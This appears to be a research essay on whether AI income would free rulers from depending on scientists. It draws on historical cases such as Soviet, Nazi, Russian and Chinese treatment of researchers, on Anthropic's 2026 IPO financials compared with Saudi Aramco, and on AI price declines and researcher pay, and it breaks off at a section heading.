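In 1968 Sakharov's essay calling for intellectual freedom appeared abroad, and the government removed him from secret work. By then, other people could design the weapons. In 1980 the government exiled him without trial to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners, for criticising the invasion of Afghanistan. He stayed there until Mikhail Gorbachev let him return in December 1986.

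Sakharov's fame still gave him some protection. He kept his membership of the Academy even in exile, while Yuri Orlov, a less famous physicist who had founded a group to monitor human rights, was sentenced to seven years in a labour camp in 1978. But Sakharov made his broadest demands after the state had stopped needing him, and AI researchers would be in the same position if they waited until AI could do their jobs before making demands.

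### Computing and mass education

The Soviet Union had great success with rockets and nuclear weapons but fell far behind in computing. At the end of the 1960s its planners decided to copy IBM's computers instead of developing the country's own designs. *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (Frey, 2025) compares Silicon Valley with Zelenograd, the city that Khrushchev's government built near Moscow as its counterpart. Officials in Moscow directed the research in Zelenograd, while engineers in California could join another company or start their own if an employer rejected their ideas. Frey blames this difference for the Soviet failure, rather than a shortage of scientific talent.

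Ordinary citizens gained most from Soviet science through education. The number of scientific workers rose from about 160,000 in 1950 to 1.5 million in the 1980s, and the state paid to train them. This expansion is the best Soviet evidence that a ruler's need for scientists can benefit a large part of the population. But the state also needed millions of engineers, doctors and literate soldiers, so it might have built most of the schools even if it hadn't needed scientists.

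### What Nazi Germany lost by dismissing its scientists

The Nazi government showed how much damage to its science a regime may accept. In April 1933, within three months of taking power, it passed a law that removed Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included university professors. Max Planck, who led the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, Germany's main group of research institutes, met Hitler that spring to speak up for Jewish scientists. Hitler flew into a rage, and Planck felt he could only "fall silent and leave", according to The New World's *Max Planck's lessons for scientists*. The society then dismissed 126 people, 104 of them scientists, according to the Max Planck Society's *Jewish scientists are dismissed from the Kaiser Wilhelm Institutes*.

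The dismissals allow economists to estimate what good scientists are worth. Normally this is difficult, because the best students choose the best departments. In 1933 some departments suddenly lost excellent professors for reasons unrelated to their students, while others lost nobody. About 18% of mathematics professors lost their posts, and Göttingen, perhaps the best mathematics department in the world, lost more than half of its professors. Waldinger (2010), in *Quality matters*, compared what became of doctoral students in mathematics before and after the dismissals. A one-standard-deviation difference in faculty quality, which is roughly the gap between an average department and a clearly good one, had these effects:

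| Outcome for a doctoral student | Effect of better professors |
|---|---|
| Publishing the dissertation in a top journal | 13 percentage points more likely |
| Becoming a full professor | 10 percentage points more likely |
| Having work that others ever cite | 16 percentage points more likely |
| Lifetime citations | 6.3 more |

The professors' colleagues seem to have suffered less. *Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) uses data on all the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities between 1925 and 1938. Those who stayed were no less productive after their university lost colleagues, even very distinguished ones. So a regime that expels scientists loses their work at once, and much of the remaining damage appears years later, when their students would have been doing their best work. But most scientists in the 1930s worked alone or in small groups. AI researchers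 work in large teams, so losing a few people might do more harm to their colleagues' work.

University departments recovered more easily from losing buildings than from losing scientists. Waldinger's 2016 study, *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, compared the dismissals with the wartime bombing of universities. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, an effect that lasted for decades, while losing 10% of its buildings lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered.

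Germany's rivals gained some of what it lost. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, compared US chemical patents in the fields of Jewish émigrés from Germany with those in the fields of other German chemists. Patents by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields.

None of this restrained the government. Its 1933 law made no exception for scientific ability, and its exemption for many Jews who had fought in the First World War ended in 1935. Two Nobel laureates campaigned for an "Aryan physics" without Einstein's theories, but officials eventually ignored them, according to Scientific American's *How 2 Pro-Nazi Nobelists Attacked Einstein's "Jewish Science"*. As in Stalin's Soviet Union, useful physics survived, but that did not protect the people whom the regime persecuted.

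### Russian technology workers after 2022

A milder and more recent example is Russia, where many programmers left after the country invaded Ukraine in February 2022. That December, the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that about 100,000 technology specialists were abroad, or a tenth of the staff of Russian IT companies. He added that 80% of them still worked for Russian employers, so the economy had lost much less than a tenth of the industry's work.

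The Russian government quickly offered the remaining technology workers reasons to stay. A decree of 2 March 2022 exempted technology companies from profit tax for three years and gave their employees cheap mortgages and a deferral of military service. When Vladimir Putin called up 300,000 reservists that September, the defence ministry exempted many graduates who worked for approved technology companies, along with some workers in telecommunications, finance and the media.

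These were valuable concessions, and the government made them within days of seeing a shortage. But exempting programmers did not reduce the number of men the army wanted, so others had to go in their place. Recruiters called up many men in poor regions such as Buryatia and Dagestan. Technology workers gained no more right to criticise the war than other Russians had. Two days after the March decree, a new law made spreading "false information" about the army punishable by up to fifteen years in prison.

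Losing skilled workers reduces a ruler's income, but it may also remove critics. Emigration may even have made Putin safer, because many of those who left opposed the war, and people abroad can't easily join a protest in Moscow.

### Protecting Chinese scientists during the Cultural Revolution

China's government protected weapons scientists while it attacked other educated people. During the Cultural Revolution, which Mao Zedong began in 1966, universities stopped admitting students for several years, and militants beat and humiliated teachers. China still exploded its first hydrogen bomb in June 1967. After a mob beat the missile scientist Yao Tongbin to death in 1968, Premier Zhou Enlai ordered protection for a list of important scientists.

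A ruler can urgently need scientists and still close the institutions that train new ones. Mao already had enough experts to build the bomb, so closing the universities did him little harm in the short run.

### When the police are the customers

Modern China depends on far more scientists, and its government buys much of what some of them make. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studies whether facial-recognition AI helps the government control unrest, and whether government purchases in turn help the companies that make it innovate. The paper combines news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government contracts. It identifies 7,837 facial-recognition companies and counts the new software each one registered.

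Local police in China bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after unrest in their prefecture (an area roughly the size of a large county). A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest raised purchases by about 0.2 standard deviations. Prosperous places might have both more protests and more money for AI, so Beraja and colleagues also used the weather to estimate the effect. On days when people were protesting elsewhere in China, conditions such as thunder affected whether a local protest took place. Unrest that the weather predicted raised purchases by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

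The purchases seem to have helped suppress protests. In places where the police already had more of this AI, weather that usually encouraged protests had less effect. An extra standard deviation of AI reduced the effect by about a quarter, though this estimate is somewhat uncertain because it is only weakly significant in some versions of the analysis. The reduction was at least half when the police had also bought cameras. AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools made no clear difference. Police departments that bought AI also hired fewer new officers the next year. This is early and limited evidence for the worry that AI will make rulers less dependent on the people who enforce their orders.

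The companies also gained. The next table shows how many more software products a company had made two years after its first police contract, when that contract followed unrest.

| Comparison | All software | Government software | Commercial software |
|---|---|---|---|
| With companies that had no such contract | 10.7 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| With companies whose first contract came from another agency in a similar place | 9.8 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
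| The same, allowing for the size of the company and the contract | 4.0 | −0.1 | 2.0 |

About ten products is almost half the number an average company had made before its first contract. The smaller figures in the last row are not statistically distinguishable from zero, though most versions of the analysis did find a clear effect. Beraja and colleagues argue that controlling for the contract's size removes part of what they want to measure, since money is one way a contract helps. Companies with police contracts were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting, a large increase given that only about 1% of such companies exported.

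In this case, the government's need for innovators made ordinary citizens worse off. The companies received money and access to police data, and the public found it harder to protest. Beraja and colleagues expect this to happen when a technology strengthens the ruler and the ruler's purchases lead to innovation elsewhere. Facial recognition fits both conditions unusually well. A language model that helps companies write software might not, although a government could also use it for censorship. Counts of registered software are a poor measure of quality, and Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that most of the products were small advances. They do not claim that China's stability or its success in AI comes mainly from this cycle.

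### Keeping Chinese researchers at home

China has tried hard to attract scientists. The Thousand Talents Plan, which began in 2008, offered people working abroad high pay and generous research funds. Large cities give sought-after graduates residence permits that let their children attend good local schools, while many migrant workers who have lived there for years cannot get them. In October 2025 the government introduced the K visa, which lets young foreign science graduates enter the country without a job offer. Some companies in the province of Hainan can apply for access to websites that the government otherwise blocks.

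Since 2026 the government has also made it harder for AI researchers to leave. According to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), the government had reportedly stopped senior AI engineers from travelling because it feared Western companies would recruit them. A September 2026 article in the Slovenian magazine Monitor, *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino*, describes a wider policy under which founders of promising start-ups and leading researchers at companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba need Beijing's permission even for short private trips. The rule now also covers their spouses and children.

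Broader rules took effect on 15 September 2026. They let officials stop citizens from leaving China if they engage in illegal activities that threaten national or industrial security (ABC News, *China can block citizens from leaving over national security*, 2026). Analysts were concerned about how many people the rules could cover (Pandey, *China Tightens Travel Rules, Imposes Exit Bans*). Ordinary citizens were worried too. The rules suit a government's fear of losing experts, but they have also restricted other people's freedom.

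These rules could backfire. A talented Chinese student in California now has a reason not to return, and a researcher in Beijing has a reason to leave before becoming well known. But the government may care more about keeping the secrets and skills of its current researchers than about recruiting the next generation, especially if it expects AI to do much of the research soon.

Democracies have sometimes treated scientists similarly. The United States suspected the rocket engineer Qian Xuesen of communism and prevented him from leaving for five years. It let him go to China in 1955, and he later led the Chinese missile programme.

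### Does control eventually stifle innovation?

Frey argues that central control works well for catching up but badly at the frontier of technology. Officials can organise a country to copy a known method because they know what success looks like. Nobody knows which new idea will work, so progress at the frontier requires many independent people who can try different things. Frey thinks China is moving in the wrong direction. Politically reliable companies get the licences, loans and contracts, and officials who must show results encourage companies to file large numbers of nearly worthless patents. DeepSeek became one of China's most innovative AI companies without strong political connections, but it has little legal protection if the government turns against it.

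If Frey is right, a ruler who wants AI income for decades will have to leave researchers and companies some independence. That would not necessarily help other citizens, because Frey's remedy for stagnation is competition between companies, which does not require elections. Several of Frey's examples of stagnation are democracies. Japanese car workers were 17% more productive than American ones by 1980, but Japan's large, closely linked companies then missed the shift to software. Much of western Europe also did well while it could copy American methods, then fell behind in computing.

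China's record so far is mostly evidence against Frey's view. Chinese companies took the first four places in one US government ranking of facial-recognition software that Beraja and colleagues cite. China also makes the best open-weight models, though they remain some months behind the leading American models. Frey could reply that staying a few months behind is catching up, which central control does well, and that Soviet growth also looked impressive for decades. But a government might be satisfied with second place if its companies still earned enough.

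Frey doubted that larger AI models would be enough, because language models had scored only about 5% on ARC, a test of reasoning. OpenAI's o3 model had already scored 76% on a version of the test in December 2024, which weakens this part of his argument. But o3 relied on a new way of training models to reason as well as more computing power, so its success also supports Frey's view that progress needs new ideas.

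The effects Frey describes may also come too late to matter. The Soviet economy took several decades to stagnate, and the main question about AI is whether its development will still need human researchers in ten years. AI systems doing research could explore thousands of different ideas inside one company, without rival firms or engineers who move between them. They might all make the same mistakes if they were copies of one model, and whoever owned the computers would still decide which ideas to pursue. But the owner could get some of the benefits of a free research community without giving human researchers that freedom.

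### Choosing the cases

These countries are famous partly because they combined great science with harsh government, so they are weak evidence of how often the combination occurs. The record would look more hopeful if it included South Korea and Taiwan, which became democracies after decades of investment in education, and worse if it included more dictatorships that got what they wanted from their experts. But a few cases are enough to refute the claim that a ruler who needs scientists must give everyone freedom, since Stalin built the bomb without doing so.

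It is harder to say how these governments would have behaved if they had not needed scientists. Stalin might have treated physicists as badly as geneticists, and Russia would probably have sent its programmers to the front. The statistical studies are better at separating cause from effect, but they measure publications, patents, protests and software, not whether a ruler becomes less repressive when scientists become more valuable.

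Most of these governments also wanted science for weapons or policing, whereas a ruler who lived on AI income would need customers. Foreign customers might refuse to send private data to a company that a dictator controlled, which would give the ruler a reason for restraint that Stalin did not have when he relied on Soviet bomb designers. But they might accept the risk if the model were good and cheap, and oil buyers have rarely asked how a government treats its people.

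## Company accounts and prices as evidence on how fast AI income fades

A government that relied on AI income would need to know how long customers would keep paying if new models stopped coming. The first detailed accounts of a leading AI company appeared in October 2026 in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document American companies must file before they first sell shares to the public. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added its third-quarter results a week later.

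### Anthropic's revenue and compute

Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025 (Parekh 2026, *AI*). The company took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 (Strauss and O'Reilly 2026, *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*).

The company's largest cost is compute and infrastructure, which covers research and training as well as answering customers' requests. In 2023 this cost was more than ten times revenue. The annual percentages in the next table come from Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), and the third-quarter figures come from Dina's *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (2026).

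| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $430 million | 1,056% |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion | 160% |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72% |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% |

The share was 55% for the first half of 2026. Huxiu gives 48% for the half-year, but that is the figure for the second quarter alone.

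The fall from 160% to 48% doesn't mean that Anthropic needed less research. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that the company usually contracts for compute 12 to 18 months ahead, and compare it to an airline that must pay for its aircraft whether or not the seats are full. When sales suddenly jump, the same compute bill becomes a smaller share of revenue. In the second quarter, revenue rose by 144% and compute costs by only 64%, and Anthropic made its first quarterly operating profit, $974 million.

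Anthropic lost $567 million from operations in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company blamed $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, which cost much more than compute under its long-term contracts, and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Dina cites a TechCrunch article that called the lower margin more likely a blip than a lasting problem.

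The much larger net loss in the headlines, $104 billion over nine months, is a poor measure of how the business is doing. About $94 billion of it arose because shares that Anthropic had promised to some of its lenders rose in value.

### What the next model costs

Measuring how much of this income is rent requires separating the cost of serving current customers from the cost of developing future models. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026. Kahn describes the $9.7 billion as computing and infrastructure costs, but it exceeds the whole compute bill of $8.9 billion, so it probably includes researchers' pay. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) gives a compatible split of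 the compute bill, with less than a third going to serving customers and most of it to research.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what Anthropic would have earned if it had done no research and kept every customer. It lost $693 million from operations in those six months. Adding back the $9.7 billion turns this into a profit of $9.0 billion, or 55% of revenue. A more cautious estimate adds back only the compute that wasn't serving customers, about $6.5 billion, and gives a profit of 36% of revenue.

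Either margin would be good for an oil company. But Anthropic could not have saved all this money at once by giving up research, because it had already promised to pay for much of the compute. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630 billion in seven infrastructure deals, 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel. A company that gave up research would have to find other uses for the chips or rent them out.

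### Comparison with Saudi Aramco

Saudi Aramco is a natural comparison because its income pays for much of the Saudi government. The Aramco figures below are rounded from its annual report for 2024.

| | Saudi Aramco, 2024 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development as a share of revenue | under 0.5% | about 60% (first half) |
| Operating profit as a share of revenue | about 47% | −4% (first nine months) |
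| Employees | about 75,000 | about 5,300 |
| Revenue per employee | about $5.8 million | over $6.6 million |
| Operating profit per employee | about $2.7 million | a loss of about $240,000 |

The share of revenue that Anthropic spends on research is over a hundred times Aramco's. Aramco also has to reinvest, and in 2024 it put about $53 billion, or 12% of its revenue, into capital projects, but most of that paid for established types of wells, pipelines and plants.

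Anthropic and Aramco look alike in revenue per employee. Anthropic's was $1.4 million in the year to September 2025 and over $6.6 million in the following year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). That is already higher than Aramco's. A government that taxed such a company would draw on the work of very few people, as the theory of the rentier state requires.

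Aramco and Anthropic both have high revenue per employee, but for different reasons. Aramco's oil sells for far more than it costs to pump, and most of the difference goes to the Saudi state through royalties, taxes and dividends. Anthropic pays most of its revenue to its compute suppliers, which employ many people themselves. In the third quarter it spent almost six times as much on compute as on staff. A company that resells expensive supplies can have very high revenue per employee without earning any rent.

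Anthropic reached this figure while its staff grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, and its revenue grew much faster. The number of employees also doesn't show how much a company needs them. If Aramco dismissed everyone except the people who run and repair its equipment, it could still sell oil for decades. Anthropic could presumably keep its present models online with a small crew too, but its income would depend on customers continuing to want those models.

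### How firmly customers are committed

At the end of 2024, Aramco reported reserves equivalent to about 250 billion barrels of oil, enough for more than 50 years at that year's output. The closest equivalent in Anthropic's accounts is revenue that customers have already contracted to pay for future service. Kahn puts this at about $10.8 billion in June 2026, less than the company took in during the previous three months.

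An order book differs from a reserve, and Aramco's customers haven't promised to buy oil for 50 years either. But if one refinery refuses a barrel, Aramco can sell it to another, whereas an outdated model is worth less to every customer.

Most of Anthropic's customers pay by use. Businesses that pay this way supplied about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic's own obligations last much longer. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, reports that the company's amended filing lists $895 billion of commitments, nearly all for compute, and that about half of the total falls due before the end of 2030.

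Anthropic told investors that to pay for these commitments, "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." It attributes its growth so far to a series of model and product launches. Huxiu describes two loops in the filing, in which wider use of Claude helps improve it and the income from that use pays for more research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to do much of the work of improving AI.

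These statements are fair, though not independent, evidence of what Anthropic's managers believe. Companies selling shares have a legal incentive to list everything that could go wrong, and Anthropic also needs to explain its high research spending to investors.

### Falling prices

Prices are more direct evidence of how soon an old model loses its value. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* gives an example behind Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate that prices fall 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents, or 750 times less, less than 18 months later.

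Anthropic also cuts the price of work its older models could already do. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 5.5 reduced customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Claude Opus 5. If customers had given Claude the same amount of work as before, Anthropic would have lost about 40% of that revenue. To keep its revenue level, it needed them to give Claude about 67% more work.

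So far, customers have wanted far more work done. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12 times its revenue a year earlier. If the company had sold only one fixed level of ability, at a price that fell 13-fold over the year, customers would have had to buy about 160 times as much to produce that growth. They probably bought much less than that and paid more for newer models that could do harder work.

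The accounts don't show how much of the growth came from more use and how much from better models. AI companies bill mainly by the token, a small piece of text or other data. Strauss and O'Reilly complain that Anthropic discloses neither how many tokens it processes nor what it earns and spends on each. American regulators require oil producers to report their output, the average price they receive, and the average cost of producing a barrel. With similar figures for each Claude model, an analyst could see how quickly the price of an old model falls and how long customers keep using it.

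### How soon others can offer the same thing

Once an open-weight model matches a company's best model, the company will struggle to charge much more than the cost of the compute, because anyone with enough compute can run the open-weight model. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the frontier by about three months on average. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models on one widely used index on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight models are still some months behind the leading closed ones.

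If the lag is six months, a company that stopped research today would face a freely available model as good as its own in about six months. It might keep some customers for longer, because a free model with the same test scores may be worse at real work, for example if its developers trained it to do well on well-known tests. It could also lose customers sooner, because its closest competitors sell closed models that may already be as good.

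Rivals can also copy a model by buying a large number of its answers and training their own model to imitate them, a method called distillation. In March 2023, Stanford researchers collected 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model and used them to train Alpaca, a small model that followed instructions in a similar way. Collecting the examples and training the model cost less than $600 in total.

Cheap copies of AI models were often worse than they seemed. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) tested copies like Alpaca. They had picked up the original's confident style, which impressed human judges, but they had hardly improved on tasks that the copied examples didn't cover. Copying step-by-step reasoning has worked better. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several small models on about 800,000 examples made with its own R1 model, and they became much better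 at mathematics and programming.

Anthropic alleged in February 2026 that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this accusation, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the companies learned from them.

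A rival can buy a model's answers and use them to help build a better model, whereas buying oil doesn't help anyone make an oil field. An AI company therefore loses part of its lead by selling its product. Copying also makes followers depend on leaders. If all the leading companies stopped research together, followers would soon have nothing better to imitate, and old models would keep their value for longer. A company that stopped alone wouldn't get this benefit, because its rivals could still copy the other leaders.

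### Companies whose models fell behind

OpenAI had the best-known models in 2023, but many programmers came to prefer Anthropic's Claude over the next two years. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* that OpenAI's share of what businesses spent on building language models into their own software fell from 50% in 2023 to 25% by mid-2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 32%. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so its estimates may be biased in the company's favor, but OpenAI's large loss of share is consistent with the reputation of the two companies' models among programmers.

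Few customers had to leave for OpenAI to lose half its share. The market was growing so fast that this could happen mainly because OpenAI won less of the new spending, while its revenue continued to rise. Of the businesses Menlo surveyed, only 11% had switched suppliers over the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier and 23% had changed nothing.

Old models lost their users far more quickly. According to Menlo, a month after Anthropic released Claude 4, 45% of Anthropic's business users were on the new Sonnet model, and the share using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had dropped from 83% to 16%. These customers stayed with Anthropic because it had a better model to offer. Nobody knows how many would have kept using the older model if only a competitor had released a better one.

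Anthropic may have fallen behind in the summer of 2026. Its revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, compared with 144% in the second. For the first time, it added fewer dollars of revenue than in the quarter before (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, First Read*, 2026). Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals' models. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, the way Anthropic retained customers' data put some people off its Fable model, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive.

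This reading is plausible, but one quarter is weak evidence for it. Mowshowitz mentions claims that people use less AI in the summer, and he expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. A company can hardly keep more than doubling its revenue every three months. Anthropic was also renting extra compute at high prices during the quarter, which would be odd if it had far fewer customers than it expected, although it may have wanted the compute for research.

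If Mowshowitz is right, the episode is also evidence against AI income fading very rapidly, because Anthropic added $5.4 billion to its quarterly revenue while its models were weaker than its main competitor's. Falling behind for a few months seems to have slowed Anthropic's growth without reducing the income it already had.

OpenAI's revenue then seems to have stalled. Fortune, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported in December that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026 and had hardly changed in two months. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Axios reported in October that a widely quoted figure of $70 billion had counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. The apparent drop from September is therefore due to a change in accounting. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating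 loss of $10.9 billion.

OpenAI's flat revenue over those two months does not show how fast its income would have fallen without new models, because it kept releasing them. If its income would otherwise have fallen as fast as the price of a given level of ability, it would have lost about 35% in that time, and the new models would have had to make up the whole amount. If customers are loyal, the new models may have added very little revenue.

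The American government loses little tax revenue when customers move from Anthropic to OpenAI, because it can tax both companies. It would lose revenue if those customers moved to Moonshot, a Chinese company.

### Income without a technical lead

Anthropic's prices suggest that a company can earn a large margin without being clearly ahead. In the first half of 2026, it took in almost seven dollars for every dollar it spent serving customers. If those customers had seen rival models as perfect substitutes, competition should have pushed prices much closer to cost. The true margin is somewhat smaller, because Anthropic counts as revenue the share that cloud companies keep from sales made through them. Sacra cautions that the ratio of revenue to total compute, which was 1.72 in the third quarter, doesn't measure this margin, because total compute includes research.

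Habit and the trouble of switching probably account for some of this margin. A business that has built Claude into its software can sometimes change models by altering a line of code, but it then has to test everything again and rewrite instructions written for Claude. Anthropic reported a net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier, including any who had left, were spending nine times as much. Such a high figure rules out a mass departure, but those customers received several better models during the year, so the figure doesn't show how much they would have kept spending on the old one.

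Large customers matter most here because about 11,900 of them, each paying at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, provided 74% of Anthropic's revenue. Some 40 million smaller customers provided the rest. A large business finds it harder to switch, but it also has more reason to pay someone to compare models every few months. Anthropic has been offering businesses discounts for signing multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, in effect accepting a lower price now for income that will last longer.

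Control over how people reach AI can also protect income. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by October 2025, and many of them would hardly notice if another company's model scored slightly higher on a test. Anthropic has less of this protection because it makes more than 40% of its sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These companies already have the customer's payment details and trust, and they can offer a rival's model on the same page. If models became interchangeable, the marketplace owners would be in a better position than the model makers.

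Scarce compute may protect income even better. If customers want more AI than the world's chips can provide, a company with plenty of chips can earn money from an inferior model, or even from someone else's open-weight one. In 2026 compute was so scarce that renting it short-term cost much more than under contracts signed years before, so a company's old contracts were valuable whatever it ran on the chips. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues from Anthropic's example that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. If so, the limit may be factories and electricity, which new competitors would find hard to buy quickly.

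Income from scarce chips is closer to oil income, because the company that holds them needs few new ideas to earn it, but it doesn't last as long. Anthropic's equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom run for five years, and newer chips do more work per dollar and per unit of electricity. When the leases end, Broadcom and its suppliers can raise prices and take much of the profit that comes from the chips' scarcity.

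### No leading company has stopped

No leading AI company has yet stopped its research and kept selling, so nobody has observed how fast income would fade without new research. Every figure for revenue, retention or market share comes from companies that were releasing new models at the time. Companies have also often withdrawn old models, so nobody can see how long customers would have kept paying for them.

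Older technologies offer a rough substitute. BlackBerry dominated the business smartphone market before the iPhone. Its revenue fell from $18.4 billion in the year to early 2012 to $3.3 billion three years later, even though it continued to spend heavily on research. AOL, which sold internet access over telephone lines, lost its subscribers to broadband much more slowly, going from nearly 27 million in the United States in 2002 to about 2 million in 2015.

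The next table applies these rates to Anthropic, starting from annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion and assuming that 55% of this would be profit if research stopped. The last column adds up all future profit, ignoring interest.

| If profit fell as fast as | Fall per year | Time to halve | All future profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price of a given level of AI ability | 92% | 3 months | $14 billion |
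| BlackBerry's revenue | 43% | 15 months | $65 billion |
| AOL's subscriptions | 18% | 3.4 years | $180 billion |
| World oil output without investment | 8% | over 8 years | $440 billion |

BlackBerry's rate of decline seems a more reasonable guess for Anthropic than the other rows, although BlackBerry and AOL are famous failures and other old products, such as Microsoft Windows, have kept their customers much better. The fall in prices for a fixed level of ability overstates how fast income would fade, because customers don't all switch as soon as they can. AOL's rate is probably too slow, since many of its subscribers were households that never got round to cancelling, while most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by use and monitor their spending.

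Investors don't seem to be paying for the income from existing models. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the close of its first day of trading in November 2026. Even if the profit from its existing models faded as slowly as the world's oil output would without investment, it would total only a quarter of that sum. The existing models could justify the price by themselves only if their profit fell by no more than about 2% a year, like the output of an old Middle Eastern oil field. Investors must therefore expect Anthropic to keep producing better models, though they may not care whether people or AI systems invent them.

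## Pay, departures and protests as evidence of researchers' bargaining power

AI companies have offered a few researchers more than $100 million each, so the companies evidently think their next models depend on people who are scarce. It is less clear what these researchers can obtain besides money. Since 2018, staff at AI companies have tried to stop military contracts, bring back a dismissed chief executive, and persuade the American government to prepare for slowing AI down.

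### How many researchers are hard to replace

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026. OpenAI had about 4,500 early that year and planned to reach 8,000 by year-end. Google DeepMind has several thousand. Together they employ perhaps 20,000 people, many of whom work in sales, law or finance.

Far fewer people can make a large difference to a frontier model. Reuters reported in 2025 that estimates ranged from a few dozen researchers to about a thousand. Naveen Rao, then head of AI at the software company Databricks, thought fewer than 1,000 people in the world could build such a model. These are informal guesses that nobody has a good way to check.

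Departures give some idea of how replaceable the best-known researchers are. By the end of 2024, only three of OpenAI's eleven founders still worked there, yet the company kept releasing some of the best models. But researchers who leave can hurt a company more by competing with it than by no longer working there. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and by late 2026 it was selling about as much as OpenAI.

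The Chinese company DeepSeek is evidence that others can learn the skills. Its R1 model came close to the best American models in early 2025. The paper on R1 listed about 200 contributors, many of whom the company had hired soon after they graduated from Chinese universities. They could build on work that others had already done, so DeepSeek's success doesn't show that new graduates could have done that work first.

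### What the pay offers show

In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A Meta executive replied that only a few senior people received such offers. According to *The New York Times*, the 24-year-old researcher Matt Deitke turned down an offer from Meta of about $125 million over four years and then accepted one of about $250 million. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta offered another researcher, Andrew Tulloch, up to $1.5 billion over at least six years, though Meta disputed the description.

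OpenAI responded that August with special bonuses for about 1,000 researchers and engineers, some of them worth millions of dollars. Anthropic's staff costs in the third quarter of 2026 were about $1.7 billion, or roughly $1.3 million a year per employee. The largest fortunes come from shares. Each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Each founder's stake would have been worth $20 billion at the offering price. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, described many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic as future billionaires or decamillionaires.

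Such pay partly reflects how much equipment each researcher works with. Meta spent about $72 billion on capital projects in 2025, mostly for AI. A researcher whose ideas made that equipment 0.1% more useful would be worth $72 million a year, more than Deitke's reported average pay of about $62 million. So it can make sense for a company to pay a researcher this much even if it would do almost as well without them.

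High pay also doesn't imply political influence. A football club mostly owned by Saudi Arabia's state investment fund has paid Cristiano Ronaldo around $200 million a year, but he has no say in how the country is run. An employer can settle a pay demand privately with one person, whereas a demand for free elections or an end to surveillance affects everyone. Researchers who want such a change usually have to act together, and must be willing to refuse a pay rise offered in its place. Governments can also respond to a scarcity of researchers with force, as China has by restricting its AI researchers' travel.

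### Google and Project Maven

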